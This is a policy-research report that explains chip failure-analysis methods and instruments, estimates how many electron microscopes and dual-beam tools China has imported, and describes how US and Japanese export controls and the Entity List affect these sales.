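# China's access to chip failure-analysis tools and its domestic electron microscope industry

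## What failure analysis is and which instruments it uses

Failure analysis is the process of finding out why a chip does not work. An engineer starts with a chip that has failed an electrical test, narrows the fault to a small region, strips away the material above it, and takes images and measurements to find the physical cause, such as a sliver of copper joining two wires or a crack in a transistor. Manufacturers do this mainly to raise yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because they can correct the production step that causes a defect only once they have identified it. Chip designers apply the same methods to prototypes, and reliability laboratories apply them to parts that break in use.

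SMIC, China's most advanced foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), has to work without extreme-ultraviolet lithography because of export controls. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown of a Huawei phone chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that SMIC instead builds up its finest layers in repeated patterning steps. This requires more masks, increases alignment error and makes the process more complex. More steps give defects more places to arise, so SMIC probably needs failure analysis more than a competitor with better lithography does. The instruments also matter for AI governance, because a laboratory that can take a chip apart and explain its faults may be able to interfere with controls built into it.

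### How small the features are

Node names such as 7 nm and 5 nm are labels for manufacturing generations and do not measure any part of the chip. The resolution an instrument needs depends on the chip's real dimensions, which engineers usually state as pitches. A pitch is the distance from one feature to the next of the same kind. In the transistors on these chips, current runs along a thin upright fin of silicon, and a gate lies across the fin to switch the current on and off. A dozen or so layers of wiring sit above the transistors, with the finest at the bottom.

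| Dimension | TSMC N6 (7 nm class) | SMIC N+3 (7 nm class) | TSMC N5 (5 nm class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 34 nm | 30–32 nm | 28 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm | 51 nm |
| Finest metal pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 28 nm |

The figures for N+3 and for N6, a process from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, come from Ahmad and Wagner. Their laboratory cut thin slices out of two phone chips and imaged them in a transmission electron microscope (TEM). The N5 figures come from Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, which relies largely on two scanning electron microscope (SEM) images of an Apple processor.

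A pitch includes the gap between features, so the features themselves are smaller. The narrowest wires on N+3 are 21.5 to 24 nm wide. WikiChip lists a fin width of 6 nm at the 7 nm node, and Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the tops of N+3's fins curve with a radius of about 2 nm, compared with 2.8 nm on N6. They caution that such numbers come from a handful of cuts. Even these rough values show that an instrument that resolves a few nanometres can count gates and wires, but judging the shape of a fin takes one that resolves well under a nanometre.

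### Locating the fault

A tester first applies signals to the failed chip's terminals and records the incorrect outputs. Software compares the pattern of errors with the design and suggests which part of the circuit may be faulty. Engineers then power up the chip and examine it with an optical instrument. One method uses a sensitive camera to detect the faint light that a leaking transistor gives off. Another scans a laser across the chip and records where the heat of the beam changes the current. Both methods mark a suspected fault location on a map of the circuit. At advanced nodes, both usually work from the back of the chip, because infrared light passes through silicon but not through the metal wiring on the front.

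Kirby and Gu, in *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, a 2024 white paper from the American instrument maker Thermo Fisher Scientific, put the precision of optical methods at hundreds of nanometres. This is coarse, since a spot 300 nm across covers about six gates on TSMC's N5 process. For finer work they recommend electron-beam probing, which they say has ten times better resolution. A beam of electrons scans the chip while it runs. The voltage on a wire changes how many electrons escape from it, so wires at different voltages look different.

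Thermo Fisher sells electron-beam probers, so its enthusiasm for them calls for some caution. But engineers working on 2 nm test circuits also find that optical methods no longer have enough resolution. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* (2026) covers three such cases, one of them a chain of 100 inverters, the simplest logic gate. In these cases, the engineers still used a light-emission camera, but they then needed electrical measurements inside an SEM to find the failing site.

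### Removing layers and looking with an SEM

To reach the suspect transistors, the engineer removes the wiring above them one layer at a time. At advanced nodes, engineers often do this with a beam of xenon ions. Thermo Fisher's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* describes a chemical used with the beam to keep the surface flat, because an uneven cut exposes different layers at points a micrometre apart. Stopping at the right layer is difficult. Kirby and Gu show a 5 nm chip milled this way from its tenth metal layer down to the transistor contacts. The operator monitored the electrical current through the sample stage, which changes as the beam passes from one layer to the next.

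After a layer comes off, the engineer inspects the surface in an SEM. The instrument sweeps a focused beam of electrons over a piece of the chip in a vacuum chamber and builds a scaled image from the electrons that come back at each point. Low-energy electrons, which escape only from near the surface, show its shape. Heavier elements bounce back more of the beam's electrons, so copper stands out from the insulator around it. The beam also makes the sample emit X-rays whose energies identify the elements present, and the engineer can use these to map the elements. On a 7 nm or 5 nm chip, the SEM has to separate wires 28 to 40 nm apart and show a bridge or a break that may be only a few nanometres across.

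### Measuring one transistor

A nanoprober tests electrically whether a single transistor works, which an image does not show. The sample is a chip with its wiring removed down to the transistor contacts or a low metal layer. Needles with extremely fine tips land on the contacts of one transistor while an SEM, running at very low voltage, shows the operator where they are. Some nanoprobers use an atomic force microscope instead. An electrical tester connected to the needles applies voltages and measures the current, and the engineer compares the resulting current-voltage curves with those of a healthy neighbouring transistor. The gate pitch determines how closely the contacts are spaced. On N5 it is 51 nm, and the needles must land on the contacts and hold still.

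This step determines where to cut the sample, and so whether the next step succeeds. Thermo Fisher's *Nanoprobing* puts the efficiency of TEM work at up to 90 percent with a nanoprober, several times the usual figure without one. That figure is a vendor's maximum, but the reasoning is sound, because a cut in the wrong place destroys the evidence. If the sample is the only unit a customer has returned, the analysis cannot be repeated.

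Electrical probing can damage the transistors being tested. For *Failure Analysis in Transition*, Kottur, Takia and colleagues (2026) asked about a hundred practitioners what was hardest about gate-all-around transistors, the successors to fin transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side. Fifty-six percent named structural damage during electrical probing, and 44 percent named removing layers without harming the device.

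### Cutting with an ion beam

A focused ion beam (FIB) mills a chip by firing charged atoms at its surface to knock out other atoms. It can cut a trench or a clean vertical face. With a suitable gas in the chamber, the same beam can instead deposit a patch of metal or insulator.

The choice of ion involves a trade-off between cutting speed and precision. According to the review *Recent Advances in FIB-SEM for Microstructural Characterization of Metallic Materials* (2026), a gallium source gives a spot of about 5 nm and currents of up to about 100 nanoamperes, which suits general cutting and preparing TEM samples. Xenon or argon plasma sources deliver up to ten times that current, but in a spot wider than 10 nm. Helium and neon sources can focus below half a nanometre but carry a thousandth of gallium's current, so they remove very little material.

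Imaging a sample with an ion beam wears the sample away. Most laboratories therefore use a FIB-SEM, or dual-beam instrument, which points an ion column and an electron column at the same spot in one chamber, so that the operator can cut with the ion beam and watch with the electron beam.

*A Novel Approach for Fault Detection and Failure Analysis* (2026) describes how engineers used these instruments together to examine short circuits in copper wiring stacks. They raised the power through a shorted chip until a hot spot revealed the location, and stopped before the short burned out. They then used gallium ions to cut a trench 50 to 100 micrometres from the spot and slowly extended it toward the spot, watching the exposed face in the SEM, until they saw a structure joining the wires. X-ray analysis confirmed that it was copper. On a second chip, they let the short burn through before cutting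 the cross-section. The resistance between the wires went from low to high, and the cross-section showed a small cavity where the bridge had been.

### The lamella and the TEM

To see detail too fine for a cross-section to show, the engineer needs a lamella, a slice of the chip thin enough for electrons to pass through. According to the review, the operator usually deposits a protective strip over the target, cuts away the material on both sides, undercuts the slice, lifts it out, welds it to a holder and thins it. Most of this is done with a beam at 10 to 30 kilovolts, and a final pass at 2 to 5 kilovolts removes the layer that the stronger beam damaged.

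The thickness matters because a TEM image superimposes everything in the slice. Fins on a 5 nm chip are 28 nm apart. A 20 nm slice cut parallel to the fins can isolate one of them, but a 60 nm slice would include at least two, and one could hide a crack in the other. Kirby and Gu say lamellae may be only a few tens of nanometres thick.

The TEM accelerates electrons with up to 300 kilovolts and sends them through the slice to form an image that can show columns of atoms. X-ray detectors also map the elements in the slice. The TEM can measure a 2 nm radius on a fin or find a few missing atomic layers in the insulator under a gate.

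An image of a slice shows only what the slice contains. One of Ahmad and Wagner's cuts into the Huawei chip was aimed at graphics logic but revealed a fin pattern that made no sense for logic. The element map showed that the cut had landed on a neighboring memory block. This did no harm in a teardown, where the memory was also of interest, but the same miss in a search for one faulty transistor among billions would have meant a lost sample.

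Cutting the lamella also normally ends all electrical measurement, so nanoprobing usually comes first. *Bridging a Gap between Physical and Electrical Failure Analysis* (2026) notes this problem and shows that transistors on the finished lamella can be measured if the conductive protective strip is replaced with an insulating one. However, gallium left behind by the ion beam can significantly increase the leakage current being measured.

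Faults can occur in a chip's package as well as in its transistors and the wiring above them. Practitioners in the survey by Kottur and colleagues rated faults in packages and multi-die assemblies as the most important area for the coming years, at 7.92 out of 10, compared with 7.03 for physical analysis of individual devices. Large AI chips combine several dies and stacks of memory in one package, so a laboratory that works on them also needs X-ray and acoustic imaging to look inside the package before cutting into it.

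### Circuit edit

In circuit edit, an engineer uses a beam that can both cut and deposit material to rewire a finished prototype chip. The engineer mills down to a chosen wire, cuts it or connects it to another, and tests the chip again. Thermo Fisher's *Circuit Edit Systems* lists four uses: debugging the first chips back from the foundry, improving performance while yield is still rising, making a few working units for early customers, and resolving reliability problems.

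Designers pay for circuit edits because the alternative is slow and expensive. Changing a wire the ordinary way requires new masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and then a wait for new wafers. A promotional article in Electronic Design for a circuit-edit machine puts the price of a full mask set at "millions of dollars". EAG's *Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Circuit Edit Becomes Increasingly Valuable*, from a laboratory that sells the service, emphasizes time instead, since even a week can matter to a product launch. Designers can test a correction on an edited chip before paying for new masks. Circuit editing cannot repair a production run, because each chip needs its own session under the beam.

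The finest layers are at the limit of what a focused ion beam can cut. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports trenches as narrow as 14 nm cut with neon ions, which damaged nearby circuits no more than gallium ions do. In the lowest metal layer of SMIC's N+3, the gap between neighbouring wires is about 9 to 11 nm, narrower than those trenches.

### Reading a specification sheet

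An electron microscope's resolution figure is hard to interpret without the voltage that accelerates the beam. Fast electrons are easier to focus, so makers tend to quote their best figure at 15 kilovolts or more. But fast electrons also penetrate deep into the sample, which blurs surface detail, and they can disturb the transistor under study. Chip work therefore often calls for 1 kilovolt or less, where focusing is much harder. In its product list, *Focused ion beam scanning electron microscopy*, Thermo Fisher claims a resolution better than 2 nm at 20 kilovolts for one desktop SEM, and below 1 nm at both high and low voltage for a top model. The low-voltage figure is more relevant to chip work. Resolution also depends heavily on the electron source. A field-emission gun, either heated (the Schottky type) or cold, produces a brighter and narrower beam than the tungsten filament in cheaper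 instruments.

*Beam current* is the number of charged particles that arrive each second. It determines how quickly an SEM builds up a clean image and how fast a FIB removes material. Thermo Fisher lists a xenon column with a current of 2.5 microamperes, about 25 times the upper end of the gallium range. A larger current usually means a wider spot, so laboratories dig with xenon and finish with gallium.

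*Stability* covers how far the beam, stage and needles drift during a job, and how steady the current stays. On a chip with a 51 nm gate pitch, a drift of 25 nm moves a needle about halfway to the next gate, so a nanoprobing laboratory needs a specification sheet to give drift as well as resolution.

*Throughput* is the number of samples an instrument finishes in an hour or a day. Kirby and Gu say a TEM in chip work is expected to finish 5 to 10 samples an hour, which is possible only with heavy automation of alignment and sample preparation. *ISTFA 2025 Focused Ion Beam (FIB) User Group* (2026), in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, describes a talk on how laboratories balance speed, yield and trust when they automate the preparation of lamellae. A fab that has to raise its yield depends on throughput, but a laboratory with a year to examine a dozen chips can accept a slow instrument if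 it is precise.

### Governed accelerators

A governed accelerator is an AI chip with a hardware mechanism that limits, reports or licenses its use. The mechanism is tamper-resistant to the extent that a chip owner with time and equipment cannot read its secrets or switch it off. A well-equipped laboratory attempting either would use instruments that image buried wires, measure single transistors and rewire finished circuits, so the quality and number of these instruments in China affect how much protection the hardware must provide.

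## Imported microscopes and ion-beam tools already in China

In both 2019 and 2022, China imported more electron microscopes and related instruments by value than any other country. Most of these machines probably still work, so Chinese laboratories would have many to use even if new sales stopped. By a rough estimate, China has 3,000 imported TEMs, though the true number could be anywhere from 1,400 to 4,500. Chinese buyers have also acquired about 4,000 SEMs since 2016, some of them Chinese-made. China probably has between several hundred and two thousand imported dual-beam instruments. There is too little evidence to estimate the number of nanoprobers.

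These numbers come mainly from customs data and public tenders, supplemented by university equipment registers. The instrument sellers' accounts are another possible source. All these records serve other purposes, so they rarely show whether a microscope is used on 7 nm chips or on biological samples such as pollen.

The number of instruments in China matters most to chip plants, which need many running at once. A state laboratory that wants to take apart a handful of AI chips needs only one or two good instruments of each kind, which China certainly has, nanoprobers aside.

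### Customs data

Customs officers in nearly all trading countries classify goods with the World Customs Organization's Harmonized System. Its heading 9012 covers "Microscopes other than optical microscopes; diffraction apparatus". This includes SEMs, TEMs and dual-beams, and the wording also fits atomic force microscopes. The subheadings separate whole instruments from parts but don't distinguish between kinds of microscope. China's tariff also has a single code, 90121000, for all whole instruments, according to the tariff-lookup service Treayo.

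OEC, the Observatory of Economic Complexity, which compiles trade statistics, puts China's imports under the heading at $762 million in 2022.

| Country of origin | Value in 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $207 million | 27% |
| Japan | $144 million | 19% |
| Czechia | $127 million | 17% |
| United Kingdom | $74 million | 10% |
| Germany | $47 million | 6% |
| All others | $163 million | 21% |

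China's imports from the Netherlands more than doubled in a year, rising by $119 million. Its total imports rose by about the same amount, $118 million, according to OEC's *Microscopes (excluding optical microscopes); diffraction apparatus*. Imports from Japan and the United States also rose, by $28 million and $14 million, so combined imports from all other countries must have fallen.

The table shows where companies build the instruments, which is a poor guide to who sells them. Thermo Fisher is the leading American supplier, but Westlake University's *聚焦离子束-电子束双束电镜-飞行时间二次离子质谱联用系统(FIB-SEM-TOF-SIMS)*, a register entry for one of the company's dual-beams in Hangzhou, lists Czechia as the country of manufacture. Much of what Thermo Fisher sells to China therefore counts as European trade, and the United States is not among the top five. The Dutch and Czech shares add up to 44 percent, but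 this is not Thermo Fisher's market share, because Tescan, a competitor, also builds microscopes in Czechia and the Dutch figure may include other companies' goods.

The South China Morning Post's *China enters hi-tech imaging race with new 'core' electron microscope* names three major suppliers of TEMs: JEOL and Hitachi of Japan, and FEI, an American firm that Thermo Fisher bought in 2016. Unless JEOL and Hitachi ship from plants outside Japan, together they supplied at most 19 percent of China's imports under the heading, which is Japan's share.

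Some instruments under this code are used on chip production lines rather than in laboratories, to measure and inspect wafers. India's tariff, which Treayo also covers, has a separate line under the same subheading for electron microscopes with built-in equipment for handling wafers or reticles (masks). China's figures presumably include these machines too, and they could account for a good part of the value. Israel ranks fifth among exporters on OEC's page for whole instruments, with $162 million. These exports are probably wafer-inspection tools, since Israel is a centre of that industry and not of laboratory microscopy.

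China's imports seem to have grown sharply since 2022. OEC reports that imports in September 2024 were $50.1 million, or 47.1 percent, higher than a year earlier, which implies about $156 million for the month, a fifth of the total for all of 2022. *China Import Data for Electron Microscopes Under HS Code 9012*, from the data vendor TradeInt, gives $2.05 billion for 2025, 2.7 times OEC's figure for 2022. There is some reason to doubt TradeInt's total, because the sample shipments on its page come from China, Indonesia and India, none of which is a major source of China's foreign microscopes. But the total is at least plausible, since twelve months at the September 2024 rate would come to about $1.9 billion. Neither figure comes with a breakdown by country of origin, so it is unclear whether the extra imports came from the Netherlands, Japan or somewhere else.

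Customs totals also don't identify the buyer. OEC's monthly data for individual provinces can narrow down the region but not the institution. The mainland's total excludes Hong Kong, whose imports exceeded its exports by $50.9 million in 2022. Official totals also don't identify goods that cross the border under a false description, which matters for buyers on the Entity List.

### Estimating the number of TEMs

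China reportedly imported about 300 TEMs in 2022 for over 3 billion yuan. *中国初の国産電界放出型透過電子顕微鏡が発表* (People's Daily Online, 人民網, 2024), an article on the launch of a Chinese-made TEM, gives this widely repeated figure. The South China Morning Post credits it to the newspaper Guangzhou Daily. Neither article explains where the figure came from. No customs code separates TEMs from other microscopes, so the figure may be an industry estimate or a count of individual customs declarations.

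Multiplying annual imports by service life gives a first estimate of the number of TEMs in use in China. At 300 a year, that is 3,000 if a TEM lasts 10 years and 4,500 if it lasts 15. People's Daily Online says that China had until then depended entirely on imports for its TEMs, so nearly all of them should be imported. The estimate assumes that China imported 300 every year and that 300 is the right figure for 2022.

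Three billion yuan for 300 instruments implies a price of 10 million yuan each, which looks reasonable. Henan Polytechnic University (河南理工大学, 2025) agreed in November 2025 to pay 13.99 million yuan for one field-emission TEM, including installation, training and tax.

The total is harder to believe. The South China Morning Post converts it to $416 million and puts the world market for TEMs that year at $825 million, which would give China half of all sales. Yet China took only 22 percent of world trade under heading 9012. *穿透式电子显微镜的全球市场*, a market-research report from Market Glass, forecasts that China's TEM market will grow 14.7 percent a year to reach $426.9 million in 2030. That implies a market of about $187 million in 2024, enough for about 135 TEMs at 10 million yuan each. Steady purchases at that rate would add up to only 1,350 TEMs in 10 years or about 2,000 in 15.

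The lower estimate is not necessarily the more reliable one. Market Glass values the world market at $1.1 billion in 2024, while the forecast in the South China Morning Post has it passing $1 billion only by 2028. The two forecasters evidently count different things or use different methods, which may also explain the gap between their figures for China.

Even if 300 is right for 2022, it is probably too high for earlier years. *China - Import of Microscopes Other Than Optical Microscopes and Diffraction Apparatus*, a page of aggregated trade data, shows imports more than doubling from $369 million in 2015 to $812 million in 2018. The table below starts from 300 TEMs in 2022 and assumes that TEMs made up the same share of imports under the heading in every year. The value for 2021 comes from OEC's growth figure, and the TEM number for 2020 is the midpoint between the numbers before and after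 it.

| Year | Imports under heading 9012 | Implied number of TEMs |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $369 million | 145 |
| 2016 | $493 million | 194 |
| 2017 | $591 million | 233 |
| 2018 | $812 million | 320 |
| 2019 | $797 million | 314 |
| 2020 | no figure | 284 |
| 2021 | $644 million | 254 |
| 2022 | $762 million | 300 |

These eight years add up to about 2,040 TEMs, compared with 2,400 at a constant 300 a year. If China kept importing 300 a year from 2023 to 2025, it bought about 2,800 TEMs in the 10 years to the end of 2025. If it also imported as many in each year before 2015 as in 2015, which is probably generous, the 15-year total is about 3,500.

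The later surge in imports could push these numbers up. If TEMs had kept their share of the heading as its value rose to TradeInt's $2.05 billion, the 10-year total would be about 3,800. That seems unlikely, because chip plants probably account for much of the growth, and wafer-inspection tools would raise the heading's value without adding any TEMs. *China Analysis* (2026), by the chip-research firm TechInsights, reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment were still growing in early 2026, though more slowly than before.

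The service life is also a guess. A university may keep a TEM for teaching long after 15 years, while a chip plant has reason to replace one sooner because it depends on throughput. Microscopes also need spare parts and repairs, often from the manufacturer, so an owner may have to retire one early if the manufacturer stops providing them.

Many of these TEMs are of little use for examining chips. Some are cryo-electron microscopes, an expensive kind that biologists use to image frozen proteins. In 2024, Fudan University and three other institutions installed benchtop TEMs that run at only 5 or 25 kilovolts and suit biological samples. An estimate of 3,000 TEMs in total still suggests that at least hundreds could examine a lamella from an AI chip.

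### Public tenders and the number of SEMs

Chinese public bodies generally have to publish invitations to bid for expensive equipment. These notices usually give the type of instrument, the budget and the intended use, so they provide details about buyers that customs totals lack.

The market-research firm Guanyan (观研报告网, 2026), in *中国扫描电子显微镜行业发展趋势分析与未来前景研究报告（2026-2033年）*, counts 534 SEMs in winning bids in 2025, worth 1.8 billion yuan, from 26 brands and for 385 buyers. The free summary does not list the awards and gives the firm's own compilation as the source of its charts, so an outsider cannot check the count for double counting or tell whether it includes any dual-beams.

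Guanyan's totals work out at 3.4 million yuan per instrument, and individual tenders suggest that this average, at least, is about right. In October 2025 Nanjing Forestry University (南京林业大学, 2025) invited bids for a field-emission SEM with a budget of 3.45 million yuan. A few days later it invited bids for a higher-resolution one with a budget of 3.5 million yuan. The second microscope's planned uses include examining blocks of wood, cement and asphalt. The Shanghai Environmental Monitoring Centre (上海市环境监测中心) had a budget of 1 million yuan for a small SEM to study diatoms, the microscopic algae that it uses to monitor rivers and lakes. None of the three instruments is likely to be used to examine chips.

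Guanyan puts demand in 2024 at 547 SEMs, having grown 10.41 percent a year since 2018. This implies demand of about 300 in 2018 and a total of about 2,900 from 2018 through 2024. Extending the same growth rate back to 2016 and adding the 534 from 2025 gives a total of about 4,000 over 10 years.

This total includes Chinese brands. Guanyan says imports dominate the high end of the market and names CIQTEK, a company in Hefei, as the strongest domestic brand, but its summary doesn't give the number of foreign instruments among the 534. But the total may also miss many SEMs that private companies bought without a tender, because 547 is so close to the next year's tender count that Guanyan may be counting mainly public tenders in both years.

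Universities accounted for 58.6 percent of the value of the winning bids in 2025, industrial companies for 19.2 percent and research institutes for 13 percent. Buyers in Beijing spent 260 million yuan, more than twice as much as those in Guangdong, which ranked second. If the same shares applied to the number of microscopes and to earlier years, about 2,300 of the 4,000 SEMs would be in universities, 800 in industrial companies and 500 in research institutes. The figure for companies is the least reliable because private companies can usually buy equipment without a public tender.

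Tenders also precede deliveries. Henan Polytechnic University's contract gives the supplier 12 months to deliver a TEM, so an instrument in the tender count for 2025 may not appear in the customs data until 2026. The supplier is an import-export company in Guangdong, which suggests, but does not prove, that the microscope is foreign.

### Estimating the number of dual-beam instruments

Neither the customs data nor Guanyan's tender count lists dual-beams separately, but subtraction gives a rough estimate of how many China could have imported. TEMs would account for $416 million of the $762 million of imports in 2022 if the widely repeated figure is right. Guanyan puts the SEM market at 2.011 billion yuan in 2024 and its recent growth at 9.4 percent a year, which implies about $233 million in 2022. This leaves $113 million for dual-beams and everything else. Guanyan's summary places the price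 of a dual-beam between those of an SEM and a TEM, so 10 million yuan each is a cautious assumption. At that price, $113 million a year would buy about 80 dual-beams annually, or 800 in 10 years.

This estimate may be too high because part of the $113 million went to wafer-inspection tools and part to spare parts, which made up 29 percent of world trade under the heading in 2022. But the SEM figure includes Chinese-made instruments and probably dealers' margins, neither of which appears in the import data, so the true remainder is larger. The estimate depends most on the value of TEM imports. If that was closer to the $187 million that Market Glass's forecast implies, the remainder would be about $340 million, enough for some 250 dual-beams a year.

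Some laboratories use FIBs without an electron column for circuit edit. These may not appear under heading 9012, because they are cutting tools and an importer could reasonably declare them as chipmaking machinery.

### University equipment registers

Many Chinese universities publish lists of their large instruments so that other researchers can book time on them. An entry typically gives the maker, model, purchase date and hourly fee. These lists are the best public evidence of which instruments have arrived and where they are.

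Westlake University is a private research university in Hangzhou, founded in 2018. Its entries include three imported dual-beams and a TEM, all bought within 28 months:

| Instrument | Country of manufacture | Date of purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiss Crossbeam 350, dual-beam | Germany | August 2022 |
| Thermo Fisher Helios 5 UX, dual-beam | Czechia | January 2023 |
| Thermo Fisher Helios 5 Hydra CX, dual-beam | Czechia | November 2024 |
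| Talos F200X G2, TEM | not given | December 2024 |

The Helios 5 Hydra CX is the most notable purchase. According to Westlake University's *聚焦等离子束-电子束双束电镜系统*, it can cut with xenon, argon, oxygen or nitrogen ions from a plasma source, and it was made in October 2024. Westlake bought it the following month and opened it to users in March 2025. By then the United States had been tightening its controls on chip technology for China for more than two years, but a Chinese university could evidently still get one of the better dual-beams on the market within a few months.

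The university also makes TEM lamellae on its dual-beam for outside customers, who send in samples and pay 6,000 yuan per lamella, or 10,000 yuan if the staff must cut it at low temperature. Westlake's own researchers pay 4,000 and 6,000 yuan and, unlike outsiders, may operate the instrument themselves. The number of owners therefore understates how many organizations can have work done on a dual-beam.

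Registers also have gaps. Westlake University's *聚焦离子束扫描电子显微镜(FIB)* gives August 2022 as the purchase date of the Zeiss instrument but March 2024 as the date it joined the shared network, so a 2023 count of Westlake's dual-beams from the register would have missed it. The university's *场发射高分辨透射电镜-微晶电子衍射仪* leaves the maker and country fields blank for the TEM. Only the model name identifies it as a Thermo Fisher product, so a search by manufacturer would not find it.

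Other universities publish less about their instruments. Hunan University's *Thermo Scientific focus ion beam (FIB)-Helios 5 CX dualbeam* (2021) describes another dual-beam from the same Thermo Fisher family. It gives the manufacturer's list of features but no purchase date or country of manufacture. The page dates from December 2021, so Hunan had the instrument before Westlake bought any of its three.

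Two universities are far too few to support a national total, and Westlake is unusually well funded for its size. The best check on the estimates for universities and state institutes would be a count of the entries on China's national platform, where public institutions register large research instruments for sharing. That count would still miss instruments at private companies, and probably those at any state laboratory whose work is secret.

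### Suppliers' revenue from China

A supplier's annual accounts may show its revenue from China. In principle, this figure is a good check on customs data because it includes the company's sales there wherever the tools were made. For example, a Czech-built Helios sold to Hangzhou would count towards Thermo Fisher's revenue from China.

The largest suppliers also sell many other products, so their regional sales are an imprecise measure of microscope sales. Thermo Fisher's China revenue includes laboratory chemicals, medical tests and instruments unrelated to microscopy. Hitachi's microscope business is a small part of a conglomerate. JEOL is more specialized, so its regional sales are probably the most useful of the three, but it also sells other scientific instruments and chipmaking equipment.

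Revenue also includes service contracts and spare parts for microscopes sold years earlier, so a supplier with many microscopes already installed can earn a steady income even in a year when it sells few new ones. If a company separately published its service revenue from Chinese microscope owners, that figure would be a better guide than its sales to the number still in use, since few laboratories pay to maintain an instrument they no longer use.

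### Chip plants and nanoprobers

The biggest gap in these customs totals, tender totals and university registers is that they do not show how many microscopes SMIC, Huawei or any other Chinese chip company has. If all buyers paid the same average price, industrial companies bought about 100 of the 534 SEMs in Guanyan's count for 2025, but that group also includes makers of steel, batteries and many other products. TechInsights finds that imports of chipmaking equipment are increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. The chip plants' microscopes are probably concentrated there too, though the TechInsights summary does not mention microscopes.

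Chip plants may own only a small share of China's TEMs. At Kirby and Gu's rate of 5 to 10 samples an hour, one TEM running 20 hours a day would process 100 to 200 samples. A plant with a few such instruments could examine many defects if it had enough dual-beams to cut the lamellae. Speed therefore matters more than the number of instruments, and an older university TEM that handles a few samples a day would add little to a plant's capacity. Commercial failure-analysis laboratories, which take in work from many chip companies, are in a similar position to the plants.

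Nanoprobers are even harder to count. Some are complete instruments with their own SEM, which an importer could declare under heading 9012. Others are sets of needles that a laboratory fits inside an SEM it already owns, and these might enter China as microscope parts or, under a different heading, as electrical measuring equipment. The entries from Westlake and Hunan describe dual-beams and a TEM but no nanoprobers, which is unsurprising because few university researchers need to measure single transistors on a finished commercial chip. The likely owners are chip plants, commercial laboratories and state institutes. Even a reliable count of China's SEMs would therefore be a poor guide to how many laboratories can test individual transistors at 7 nm or 5 nm.

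## How institutions on the US Entity List obtain instruments

SMIC, Huawei and China's main nuclear weapons laboratory are on the US Entity List, so a supplier needs a licence from the Commerce Department to send any of them an American microscope. They can still run instruments they bought before they were listed, buy from makers in other countries, buy through companies that the list does not name, or send samples to a laboratory that owns the right machine.

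The evidence for these channels is much stronger for other goods than for microscopes. Court cases, procurement documents and newspaper investigations show that listed Chinese institutions have received American chips, Western machine tools and chipmaking equipment. The clearest report of an electron microscope reaching a Chinese defence institute concerns a benchtop TEM for biology. Any estimate of how often listed institutions get microscopes suitable for chip work therefore rests mostly on inference.

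### What a listing does

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List. Anyone sending a listed organization an item covered by the US Export Administration Regulations needs a licence first.

The licence requirement applies even to items that other Chinese buyers can usually get without a licence. American goods that no specific control covers are classed as EAR99. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) describes how Coastal sold EAR99 brushes and related products worth $400,088 to two SMIC companies between May 2021 and May 2024, mostly through distributors but sometimes directly. BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty. Likewise, a listed laboratory that bought an American SEM legally years ago would still need its supplier to get a licence for an American replacement detector.

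The rules also cover transfers inside China. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million for Unlicensed Transfers to China's SMIC* (2026), the Shanghai affiliate of Exyte, a procurement and engineering company, admitted causing the transfer of about $2.8 million of equipment to SMIC.

US export rules also cover a microscope built in another country if it ships from American territory, or if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent for China. For Huawei and some other listed firms, the rules also cover certain goods made abroad with American technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$4.25 Million Penalty for Export Violations* describes an example of the shipping rule, in which a chipmaker paid the penalty over goods that included about 600 samples sent from the United States to China, where they apparently went on to a listed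 firm.

A machine assembled abroad can remain under US jurisdiction. In 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip production equipment, sent ion implanters to its Korean unit for assembly and then to a listed Chinese company, without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security valued the goods at about $126 million and set the penalty at $252 million, twice their value and the legal maximum. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) concludes that controlled American modules stay under US rules even inside a machine with foreign components.

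This matters for microscopes because Thermo Fisher builds many of them in Czechia. In November 2025, Henan Polytechnic University agreed to buy one of these, a Talos F200X G2 TEM from Thermo Fisher's company in Brno, according to the contract's annex (Henan Government Procurement Network, 2025). Selling the same model to a listed institute might require a US licence, depending on its American content and shipping route, but the annex gives no breakdown of parts. An American parent company also has more to lose from a mistake than a Czech or Japanese competitor does, so it may turn down such orders even where the law would allow them.

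### The rules in late 2026

Several other measures affect microscope sales to China, some of which apply to all buyers. They stood as follows in November 2026:

| Measure | What it covers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Anything under US export rules going to a named organization | In force |
| US 50 percent rule | The same, for unnamed foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
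| US control on chip-imaging SEMs | SEMs that meet a set of technical conditions, whoever the buyer | In force since September 2024 |
| Japanese control on chip-imaging SEMs | SEMs for imaging chips, whoever the buyer | In force since September 2024 |
| Japanese end-user checks | Certain uncontrolled goods, including inspection equipment | In force since October 2025 |

**The 50 percent rule.** National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that a legally separate subsidiary of a listed organization has traditionally stayed outside the Entity List's restrictions unless it is listed itself. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research firm, calls this the loophole that prompted the new rule. The rule would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties hold 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies. Their stakes add up, so a company with two listed shareholders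 holding 30 and 20 percent would be covered. Board seats or management rights alone would not bring a company under the rule.

BIS issued the rule in September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November. Just before the year ended, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months, matching the extension of the US-China trade truce. Whether the rule takes effect may depend more on the truce than on concerns about chips.

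If Entity List restrictions are extended to subsidiaries of listed entities, the change will matter most for state groups that buy equipment through subsidiaries. It would make little difference to a listed university that buys through an independent trading company, because the university does not own the trader. A sale through the trader already needs a licence if the goods fall under US rules and the university is the real customer.

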